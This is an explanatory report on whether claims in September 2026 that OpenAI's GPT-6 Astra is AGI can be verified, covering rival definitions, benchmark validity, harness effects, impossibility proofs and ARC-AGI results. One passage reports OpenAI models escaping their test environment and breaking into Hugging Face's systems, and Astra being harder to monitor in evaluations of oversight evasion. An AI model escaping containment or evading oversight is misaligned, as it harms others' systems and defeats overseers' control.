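# Does it matter for policy and safety that nobody can verify whether an AI system has reached general intelligence?

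## What is being claimed, and who would act on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability, though definitions differ in detail. For most of the term's history, researchers used it for something that did not yet exist. In September 2026, senior executives of two leading technology companies said that AGI now existed. No accepted test can confirm or refute their claims, and people who work on AI policy and safety disagree about how much that matters.

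Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, briefed reporters on September 3 for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He ended the session with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to The Verge, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*.

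Brockman also qualified the opinion heavily. He said he would "leave it up to the reader" to decide whether Astra counts (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that no contract depended on the term any longer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Siegler, who cites the exchange from The New Stack in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), thought the answer flippant. OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim to AGI (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Before the launch, Brockman guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold" (Stratechery, *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*).

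These statements make different claims. If Astra failed at a task any adult can do, that would be evidence against the statement that Astra is AGI. It would be much weaker evidence against the statement that an era has begun, which doesn't specify a system or a date.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter. "AGI has arrived," he wrote on social media on September 6, crediting Astra. He pointed out that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more on the way, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his second such announcement of the year. In March he had cited the popularity of OpenClaw, a system of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) reports that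 on an earnings call between the two announcements, he called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which is close to a contradiction because AGI is supposed to be general.

Both men sell something that the claim makes more attractive, so their word alone is weak evidence for it. OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term," according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which publishes research on the subject, examined the two statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It reported that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists.

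### Where the term comes from

Mark Gubrud gave an early definition of AGI in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He described AI systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, quotes the passage in its briefing *AGI*.

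Computer scientists took up the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in the late 1990s and early 2000s out of frustration with their own field. Programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, had mastered single tasks, and some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives this account in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone with narrower aims. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the AGI movement, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that people considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines "a nutcase."

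Machines still struggled to handle physical objects, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions of AGI then gradually dropped the physical world, until the term came to mean mastery of what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This helps to explain why Brockman, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, linked the "AGI era" to Astra's ability to operate ordinary software with a screen, keyboard and mouse. Under Gubrud's definition, which includes industrial and military operations of every kind, skill with spreadsheets and web forms would be a small part of what AGI requires.

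The best-known definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Business Standard explains that such a system must be capable across many kinds of work and do that work without a person directing each step. OpenAI has also used a looser phrase, AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Brockman did not tie his opinion to either wording. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left out one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, which is what the charter's definition concerns. By some other definitions, AGI arrived several years ago.

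### What it would take to check the claim

To verify a claim is to establish it with evidence that a competent outsider who doubted it would have to accept. Brockman and Huang expressed conviction, which a doubter cannot check. Verification in AI usually relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare systems. OSWorld 2.0, for instance, measures how well a model can operate a computer. Outsiders may be able to rerun a benchmark and confirm a score, yet still have no agreed way to conclude from the score that the system is AGI. From here on, "the label" means the statement that a system is AGI, as distinct from any particular thing the system can do.

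Deployment, which means putting a system into use outside its developer's own tests, happens by degrees. OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, its gated program for cybersecurity work, and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers within days. It reserved the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Whether Astra is safe to deploy therefore depends on which version goes to whom.

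A trigger is a condition in a contract, law or commitment that changes someone's rights or duties when it is met. An agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used to treat the label "general intelligence" as a trigger. A trigger can also be a specific ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for matching safety precautions to a model's risks, includes a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached it.

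### Who might act on the claim

The developer acts first, because it chooses whether to release the system, to whom, and with which restrictions. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after it determined that the model's cyber abilities could reach the critical threshold. It was also responding to an incident in July, when OpenAI models under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Neither Fried nor Forlini mentions the label "general intelligence" among the reasons for the delay. OpenAI needed to know which dangerous things the model could do, whether the safeguards would hold, and whether its staff would notice misbehavior. The company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight.

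A regulator needs to find out whether a system falls under a rule while there is still time to act. In September 2026, timing was as much of an obstacle as evidence. Constantin reported that the US government's review of models before release was voluntary and expressly excluded any power of preclearance. The European Commission could evaluate a model only once it was on the market. Companies and the Trump administration had not published the terms of the American arrangement, and Brockman declined to describe how it worked when reporters pressed him. Even if someone had proved on September 2 that Astra was AGI, no binding US or EU procedure would have held back the launch on that basis.

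The label could still affect regulators because some official strategies and policies mention AGI by name. Mitchell points out that the definition chosen could change how those policies apply, and the computer scientist Pei Wang considers it "simply impossible" to write a regulation that fits every definition. An official who has to enforce such a policy needs a definition that specifies which measurements would count.

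Two companies that attach money or rights to the arrival of AGI are in an easier position in one way, because they can write their own definition and name someone to rule on it without having to convince the world. Each company needs to know whether the agreed condition has been met and who has the authority to decide. But they may want opposite answers, so they can end up disputing a definition that seemed adequate when they signed.

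A state negotiating a treaty has the hardest task, because it would need to know whether another state, or a company within that state's borders, had built a system the treaty restricts. It could not rely on the other side's word. A company with a product to sell has reason to announce AGI early, and a government that had promised not to build it would have reason to deny it, so public statements like those of September would be a poor guide. The state would need evidence that holds up even if the other side is deliberately concealing what it has built, and no benchmark run with the developer's cooperation can provide that.

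The AGI label matters least to a business deciding whether to buy a system. Franzen (2026) suggests in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the more immediate significance of Astra for companies is that it works directly in browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs, without a purpose-built connection to each one. A buyer needs to know whether the system does the buyer's own tasks, how often it makes serious mistakes, and who is responsible for them. Goertzel, for example, can doubt the label and still find Astra useful. He has used it and says that it does nothing he could not do himself and lacks a creative spark, but that it works faster and he gets more done.

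Other people act on the claim without checking it. According to Musser, the term AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment and increased fears of human displacement. Siegler expected Brockman's closing line to appear in every headline and thought this would feed a growing public backlash against AI. An announcement can therefore affect investment and public opinion whether or not anyone can verify it.

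### Two positions, and three questions

One response to the September statements is to ask for better tests. On this view, companies will keep making such claims, investors and officials will keep responding to them, and only harder and more complex tests can distinguish a system with general ability from one that has become good at the existing tests. According to Scientific American, some scientists go further and say that identifying proper tests is the only way to assess whether a machine is intelligent.

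Others answer that the risk of deploying a system depends on what it can do, who can use it and which safeguards surround it, not on whether it is called AGI. METR's briefing gives this view some support, because the dangers it lists for AGI, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control, could also arise to lesser degrees from systems that fall short of AGI. People who hold this view would rather test for those dangers directly.

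The two camps can seem to contradict each other when they are answering different questions. People arguing about Astra tend to conflate three questions: whether the system is AGI, whether anyone can tell, and whether the answer would change a decision. Brockman touched on all three in a single briefing. He thought that OpenAI had reached AGI, he left others to judge for themselves, and when a reporter asked about a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. That reply addresses the consequences of the label but leaves open whether the label is correct.

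His critics did something similar. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he expected people to find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His opinion is about the system itself, and a few well-chosen tasks could support or undermine it. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks neither the definition of AGI nor any way of measuring it is stable enough to judge by. Her reason is about the evidence, and taken strictly, it shows that nobody has established that Astra is AGI. It would weaken a confident denial as much as a confident claim.

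Whether the answer would change a decision is a separate question, which can be considered without settling the other two. OpenAI could restrict Astra's cyber abilities based on a finding about those abilities, without deciding whether the model was AGI. An official enforcing a rule that applied only to AGI would have to decide whether the model was AGI.

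## Why present evidence cannot settle a claim of general intelligence

An official who had to decide whether Astra was AGI would face three obstacles. People define AGI in conflicting ways, tests measure much less than the claim covers, and a mathematical proof from January 2026 appears to rule out any reliable procedure for certifying general intelligence. More testing can reduce the second obstacle, but it cannot settle which definition to use. The proof restricts practical certification less than its wording suggests.

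### What the definitions count

People who disagree about whether a system is AGI often mean different things by the term. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) sorts the published definitions into five families by what each counts as achieving AGI.

The most familiar definitions of general intelligence require a system to match or beat people at "any" or "most" cognitive tasks. Judging by performance is reasonable, because if a system does expert work across a wide range of paid jobs, requiring some further quality can seem like hairsplitting. But these definitions don't specify which tasks or which people to use for the comparison, so whoever makes the claim can choose both, even after seeing the results.

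Another family of definitions counts the human work that machines could take over. OpenAI's charter, which uses a standard of economically valuable work, is one example. These definitions are appealing because many people care about effects on jobs. But a system can displace workers because it is cheap, without matching the way they think, and much of the evidence arrives only after companies start using it. Small differences in wording also matter a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The median was 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines.

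Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework (2023) rates how well a system performs, from "emerging" through "competent," "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman," and separately whether its abilities are narrow or general. An "emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better. The framework's creators reviewed nine earlier definitions, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and concluded that a general system needs metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for clarification, but does not need a body. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for the "competent" level, which it takes to mean roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It treats intelligence as a continuum and a precise threshold as unnecessary. That suits a researcher tracking progress, but an official applying a yes-or-no rule would still have to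 choose a threshold.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of research on human ability tests. Ten broad abilities count for 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

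This comes closer than the other families to an operational definition, one that specifies which measurements would satisfy it. But the total depends on how one chooses to combine the parts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same ability scores with a penalty for imbalance, which lowers GPT-5's total to about 24%. Both models are now old, and Hendrycks and colleagues list no scores for newer ones.

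The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns tasks it was not prepared for, rather than how well it performs or how much it already knows. He created the ARC-AGI benchmarks to measure this with puzzles that people find easy. Critics reply that the benchmarks may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

### One claim, several verdicts

Aguilera Briones tests one claim against all five families to see how much the verdict depends on the choice of family. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks. It is a composite of arguments common between 2023 and 2025, and the verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

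| Family | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Results on a chosen set of tasks | Passes, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic substitution | Human work that machines can do | Undecided without evidence that systems can replace workers broadly |
| Levels of AGI | Quality and breadth of performance | "Emerging," below "competent" |
| Psychometric | A full profile of human abilities | Refused, because of gaps such as memory storage |
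| Skill acquisition | Efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks | Refused, because systems solved few of the new puzzles |

Some researchers hold a further position, that no single definition is available or desirable, and they would decline to give a verdict at all.

The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the claim sound stronger than it is. The psychometric definition requires a system to match such a person across the whole profile of abilities, but the claim requires only that it beat the person at many separate tasks. A defender could answer that the demanding definitions set the bar in the wrong place, since no employer pays people to solve novelty puzzles. Aguilera Briones grants that this has force, but points out that it is an argument for choosing one definition over another and adds nothing to what anyone knows about the system.

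Aguilera Briones worked alone in sorting, scoring and applying the definitions, and acknowledges that independent evaluators have yet to try the method. At least one verdict may also be out of date, because Astra scored close to the maximum on a later ARC-AGI benchmark in one test setup. More testing can therefore change the verdict within a family of definitions, but it cannot determine which family the official should use.

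The arguments about Astra followed the same pattern. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* holds that Astra meets a definition the research firm had published 13 months earlier. Its analysts judged Astra on learning, collaboration and toolbuilding, but conceded that what it learns lasts only for a single session and that its collaboration is unreliable, as Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports. Forrester at least fixed its definition before seeing the model, but that definition asks only that a system be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision, which leaves out most of what "general" usually means. The AGI Society, with much the same evidence, found that nobody had shown Astra to be AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further and said that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions. He also complained that declaring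 AGI without first defining it confuses the debate, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

### Why the disagreement may last

In the 1950s the philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts," such as "art" and "democracy," whose proper use people dispute endlessly because the terms praise as well as describe. Two people can agree on every fact about a painting and still disagree about whether it is art, since calling it art is partly a judgment that it deserves admiration. Aguilera Briones thinks "general intelligence" shares several features of such concepts, but leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions, one of which is that the rival camps recognize a common example of the concept.

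Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, consider disagreement over what AGI means useful because it reveals conflicting values about which abilities are worth building. They compare AGI to fairness, which researchers have formalized in several mathematically incompatible ways. A less flattering explanation, described in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, is that people have kept revising what counts as intelligence as machines improve.

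If Gallie's idea applies, no amount of test results will get everyone to agree on a definition. But people often define contested terms for particular purposes. A legislature can define "art" for a customs tariff without resolving the philosophical question, and two companies can define AGI for a contract. Such a definition settles the disagreement only among those who accept it.

### Uneven ability

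The families would disagree less if AI systems were about equally good at everything. A system far above human level at every cognitive task would satisfy nearly all of them. Researchers call AI abilities "jagged" because a system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar. In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Todd judged that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others, though the models Todd discussed came before Astra.

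A high average score can conceal uneven ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence beside "holes" of high error, and argues that a system can do very well on average and still be difficult to use because the user cannot tell where the holes are. One of its examples is a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar.

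*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes the holes in AI performance to missing abilities, especially metacognition, the capacity to monitor and adjust one's own thinking. In one example, a model failed repeatedly at a chess endgame problem but never changed its approach, though it could have written code to check its proposed positions with a chess library it had already imported. A competent adult usually notices repeated failure and tries something else. The paper concedes that a later model may well handle this example. Its more lasting point is that people judge AI by habits they formed by judging other people. Someone who hears that a colleague has passed a hard physics exam can safely assume that the colleague can also read a bus timetable, but that assumption isn't safe for an AI system.

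### What a test score can support

A test score is limited evidence of general intelligence because testers cannot measure intelligence directly. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes criteria, which testers can measure directly, from constructs, which they cannot. Accuracy at arithmetic is a criterion, while reasoning and intelligence are constructs. A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the quality people use it to measure.

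Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly, and some developers have presented high scores as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning. They compare three claims that someone might base on a high score. The first, that the model can answer specialized multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, is mostly supported. The second, that it can answer graduate-level questions across the sciences, would also require tests in fields such as medicine and engineering, along with open-ended questions. The third, that the model has general reasoning ability, has little support. A developer would have to show, among other things, that the scores agree with other established tests of reasoning and that the ability carries over to problems outside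 science, such as logic puzzles.

Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, according to Expansión. This is strong evidence of its mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence about whether it can learn a new job or judge when a task is too hard for it.

Borrowing tests from psychology doesn't fully solve the problem. Psychologists have spent decades checking that their tests measure the same ability in different groups of people, but, as Aguilera Briones notes, nobody has established that the adapted items measure that ability in a machine. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI did not reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for their preferred answers, or on practical tasks such as extracting information from text. The comparison shows that a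 test of "intelligence" can be a bad guide to usefulness, though it doesn't settle which test is at fault, since votes for pleasant answers may be a poor measure of ability.

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close variants, appear in a model's training data. This inflates the score, because the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out. Testers can prevent much of it by keeping questions private and replacing them often. Sarma and colleagues report that there is evidence of contamination in widely used benchmarks and that leading ones often saturate within two years of release.

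Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance, and weak elicitation produces scores that are too low. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what the model sees, remembers and can use. Business Standard reports that Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on the same ARC-AGI benchmark, depending on how much of its own reasoning the harness retained between moves. OpenAI has warned that its evaluations may not match how the model behaves in ChatGPT, where the instructions and tools differ, according to Diario TI. A failed test may therefore reflect a poor setup, and a test that nobody has run is not evidence of inability. Unless testers have controlled for both contamination and elicitation, outsiders cannot treat a score as either a minimum or a maximum of what the system can do.

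*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a much better way to test. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Testers would give a system private tasks for each faculty, and an independent party would audit the tasks and the results. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The result would be a profile comparing the system with people on each faculty, with no single total.

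This plan would reduce several of the problems above, but much of it does not exist yet. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also accept that if testers judge the whole system, the intelligence they attribute to a model depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Even with perfect tests, some choices would remain, such as which people to compare a system with. A high-school graduate is an easier standard than the well-educated adult Hendrycks and colleagues use, so a system might match people under one framework and fall short under the other.

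### What 300 successes in a row would show

If testers overcame all these difficulties, drew 300 tasks at random from a large pool, and saw a system complete every one, they could put an upper limit on how often it fails.

If a system's true failure rate is p and its results on different tasks are independent, the chance that it passes n tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 straight passes is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make it even lower. Testers who see 300 straight passes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit is inversely proportional to the number of tasks, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 passes without a failure.

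This evidence is useful and can be interpreted without a definition of intelligence, but it covers only tasks drawn in the same way from the same pool. If the pool consists of office work, the 300 passes do not show whether the system can care for a sick relative or run a laboratory. Testing can also miss rare tasks within the pool. If one task in a thousand is of a kind the system always fails, a sample of 300 will contain no such task about 74% of the time. Users may also bring a different mixture of tasks. If 2% of their requests are of a kind the system always fails, its failure rate for them is at least 2%, double the limit the testers established.

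A buyer with a known workload can solve this problem by drawing the test from that workload. Dhar and colleagues recommend something similar for evaluation in general. Instead of trying to measure intelligence, they would measure performance over a stated distribution of tasks, which is a list of possible tasks with the probability of meeting each. The claim that a system is AGI does not include such a list, so anyone who tests it has to supply one, and reasonable people could supply different lists.

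### What the impossibility proofs establish

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formalizes this difficulty in a set of theorems. It defines AGI as a relation between an agent and four other things: a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. An agent counts as AGI, relative to those four, if it meets nine conditions, including breadth, transfer of learning to new tasks, robustness to small changes in a task, and well-calibrated confidence. The breadth condition requires the agent to reach a set score on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed failure rate.

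The first theorem is that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The simple proof compares a distribution concentrated on a task the agent does well with one concentrated on a task it does badly. The same reasoning would apply to any human being. The practical consequence, Majumdar concludes, is that a claim of AGI that specifies no distribution of tasks is undefined, neither true nor false.

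That may be too strong for ordinary language. When Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, his readers presumably took him to mean something like the tasks people do with their minds, which is a vague but meaningful distribution. His claim was too loose to test, but a more precise version would have been testable.

Another theorem shows that an agent can stop qualifying when the mix of tasks changes. Majumdar takes a distribution under which the agent qualifies and replaces a share of the tasks with one it fails. If that share exceeds the allowed failure rate δ, the agent no longer meets the breadth condition. The theorem requires a change larger than δ, although the paper's abstract describes such changes as arbitrarily small, and a system that fails less often than δ allows can withstand some smaller changes. Suppose the definition allows 5% failures and the system fails 1% of the time. If testers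 replace 4% of the tasks with ones it always fails, its failure rate rises to just under 5%, and it still qualifies. If they replace 5%, it doesn't. A certificate could state in advance how much change the system can withstand.

Majumdar also argues that no finite number of tests can settle the question correctly for every possible distribution. The proof uses the same kind of expression as the calculation above. If bad tasks make up a share ε of the total, the chance of missing all of them in n draws is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For any fixed share, this chance shrinks quickly as testers add tasks. The difficulty remains for systems very close to the pass mark and for distributions that nobody has specified. Testers can handle the borderline cases by declaring some results too close to call.

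Majumdar shows that AGI certification is undecidable, meaning that no computer program could take any agent's code and always answer correctly whether the agent is AGI. The result rests on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can examine an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether its behavior has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. To apply the theorem, Majumdar assumes that agents and tasks have finite descriptions in code, that a computer can simulate their interaction, and that some agents meet the definition of AGI and others don't. Majumdar adds that an AI system could not reliably certify itself in this way either.

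This does little to prevent an evaluator from certifying Astra. The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every possible agent, but an evaluator only needs to be right about Astra. Similarly, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet computer scientists still prove that particular programs stop. The theorem also doesn't apply to an evaluator who may answer "not established" or who accepts a small chance of error, as anyone using a 95% confidence level does. And if there are finitely many tasks and the resource budget sets a time limit for each, a tester could in principle run the agent on all of them, however long that took.

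The undecidability result would also apply to modest properties, such as whether a program adds numbers correctly, yet people rely on calculators every day. It therefore cannot explain why AGI in particular is hard to verify. Majumdar's simpler results come closer to explaining this, because they identify what a checkable claim has to specify: the tasks and how often each comes up, how to score them, the resources allowed, and the failure rate the claimant will tolerate.

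### Whether one general ability explains the scores

Testers could generalize beyond the tasks they sampled if performance on those tasks reliably predicted performance on others. In people, it does so to a useful degree. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical factor, which psychologists call *g* for general intelligence, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in scores.

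In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a similar factor in language models, treating the models as test takers and the benchmarks as mental tests. He calculated the combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. For 19 models with results on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, code and two levels of mathematics, one factor explained 90% of the variation, far more than in people. Part of this is because newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%.

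The factor also explained less of the variation among newer models, falling from 92% for those released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% for those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies starting to specialize, for instance by tuning models for code. The figures are provisional because each group had only seven models. Saturation could also explain the drop, since scores bunched near the top of a benchmark vary little.

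There are hints of a second factor, which separates difficult reasoning from broad recall. It appears most clearly in four models from late 2024 onward, which are too few for a statistical test. In every group large enough to test, only the general factor held up. Krakauer also finds that once he removes the general factor, the remaining correlations between benchmarks are mostly negative and average −0.24. He reads this as specialization hidden beneath general ability. The average is weak evidence of specialization, because removing a factor that five tests share almost equally pushes their remaining correlations toward an average of about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

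On balance, the results favor a strong general factor in model scores, though it may be weakening. But the factor describes differences between models. A model that outperforms others at mathematics will probably also outperform them at answering science questions, but this does not show whether any of them can do what an ordinary adult can. The five benchmarks also do not test storing new memories or learning from experience, the ability for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero.

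## Harder tests of learning in unfamiliar situations

Learning from experience is the ability that people who call for harder tests most want to measure. Their argument has four steps:

1. A system can pass a test by using skills and answers it picked up in training, or by working out something new. A high score on familiar tasks fits both explanations.
2. Only tasks that the system and its developer could not have prepared for can separate the two.
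3. A test stops doing this once the best systems score close to the maximum, or once developers know it well enough to prepare for it.
4. Anyone checking a claim of general intelligence therefore needs a new and more demanding test each time an old one wears out.

The argument assumes that a general system must be good at learning new things. Someone who prefers the definition in OpenAI's charter might not care how a system got its skills, as long as it does the work, but even they have a reason to care about its ability to learn when the work changes.

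### What each generation of ARC-AGI added

Chollet's ARC-AGI series is the best-known attempt to put the argument into practice. The first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorized answers don't help. Language models did badly on it for years, no matter how much text developers trained them on. They made real progress only in late 2024, with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering.

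ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning, and an average puzzle took people about 300 seconds instead of 30. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on it, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the series, suspects that some of this progress came from preparation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a check of Google's Gemini 3 on puzzles written purely as numbers. The model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)," the correct colors, though the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or explain which number stood for which color. The format must have appeared in its training data. That doesn't show that the model had memorized solutions, but the foundation says developers can easily get a similar benefit by having a model invent puzzles like these, solve them, check the answers with a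 program and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. Keeping the real test questions secret gives little protection if they closely resemble the public ones.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small computer games. The foundation published 25 as demonstrations, kept 55 for testing commercial models and reserved the other 55 for its annual competition. It deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares, using at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual squares. Players aren't told what the keys do or how to win, so to do well they have to explore, work out how the game responds, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go," so knowledge of human culture gives no advantage.

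### How testers turn a game into a score

Testers count the actions a system takes to finish each level and compare them with a human baseline. If the baseline is h actions and the system takes a actions, it earns (h/a)² of the credit for that level. Matching the baseline earns 100%, and taking twice as many actions earns 25%. Testers stop a system that uses five times the baseline. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last is worth five times as much as the first. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can think for any length of time before each one. A system that tries every key until something works will score badly even if it eventually wins.

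The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the foundation paid to play in 90-minute sessions at a test center in San Francisco. Only ten people tried each game, and the baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who finished that level. A game qualified for the benchmark if at least two people solved it completely.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one. The baseline for each level is the median among participants who finished it, so those who gave up did not affect it. A system that scores 100% therefore does better than the typical participant. ARC-AGI-1 offered a more direct comparison because two people took its private test, scoring 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

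### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of its successor, scored 7.8% in early July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. The ARC Prize team attributed the increase to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

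Astra's two scores followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the 62.7% to the foundation's standard harness and the 99.9% to the Provider Adapter, which uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models.

The 99.9% figure spread widely, often beside the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW had also compared them. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a large improvement in two months.

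The later results need the same care, because ARC Prize's table does not give the harness. It lists November scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that the foundation announced on December 4, separates some of the figures by harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness, so its 97.72% almost certainly came from an adapter too.

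| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
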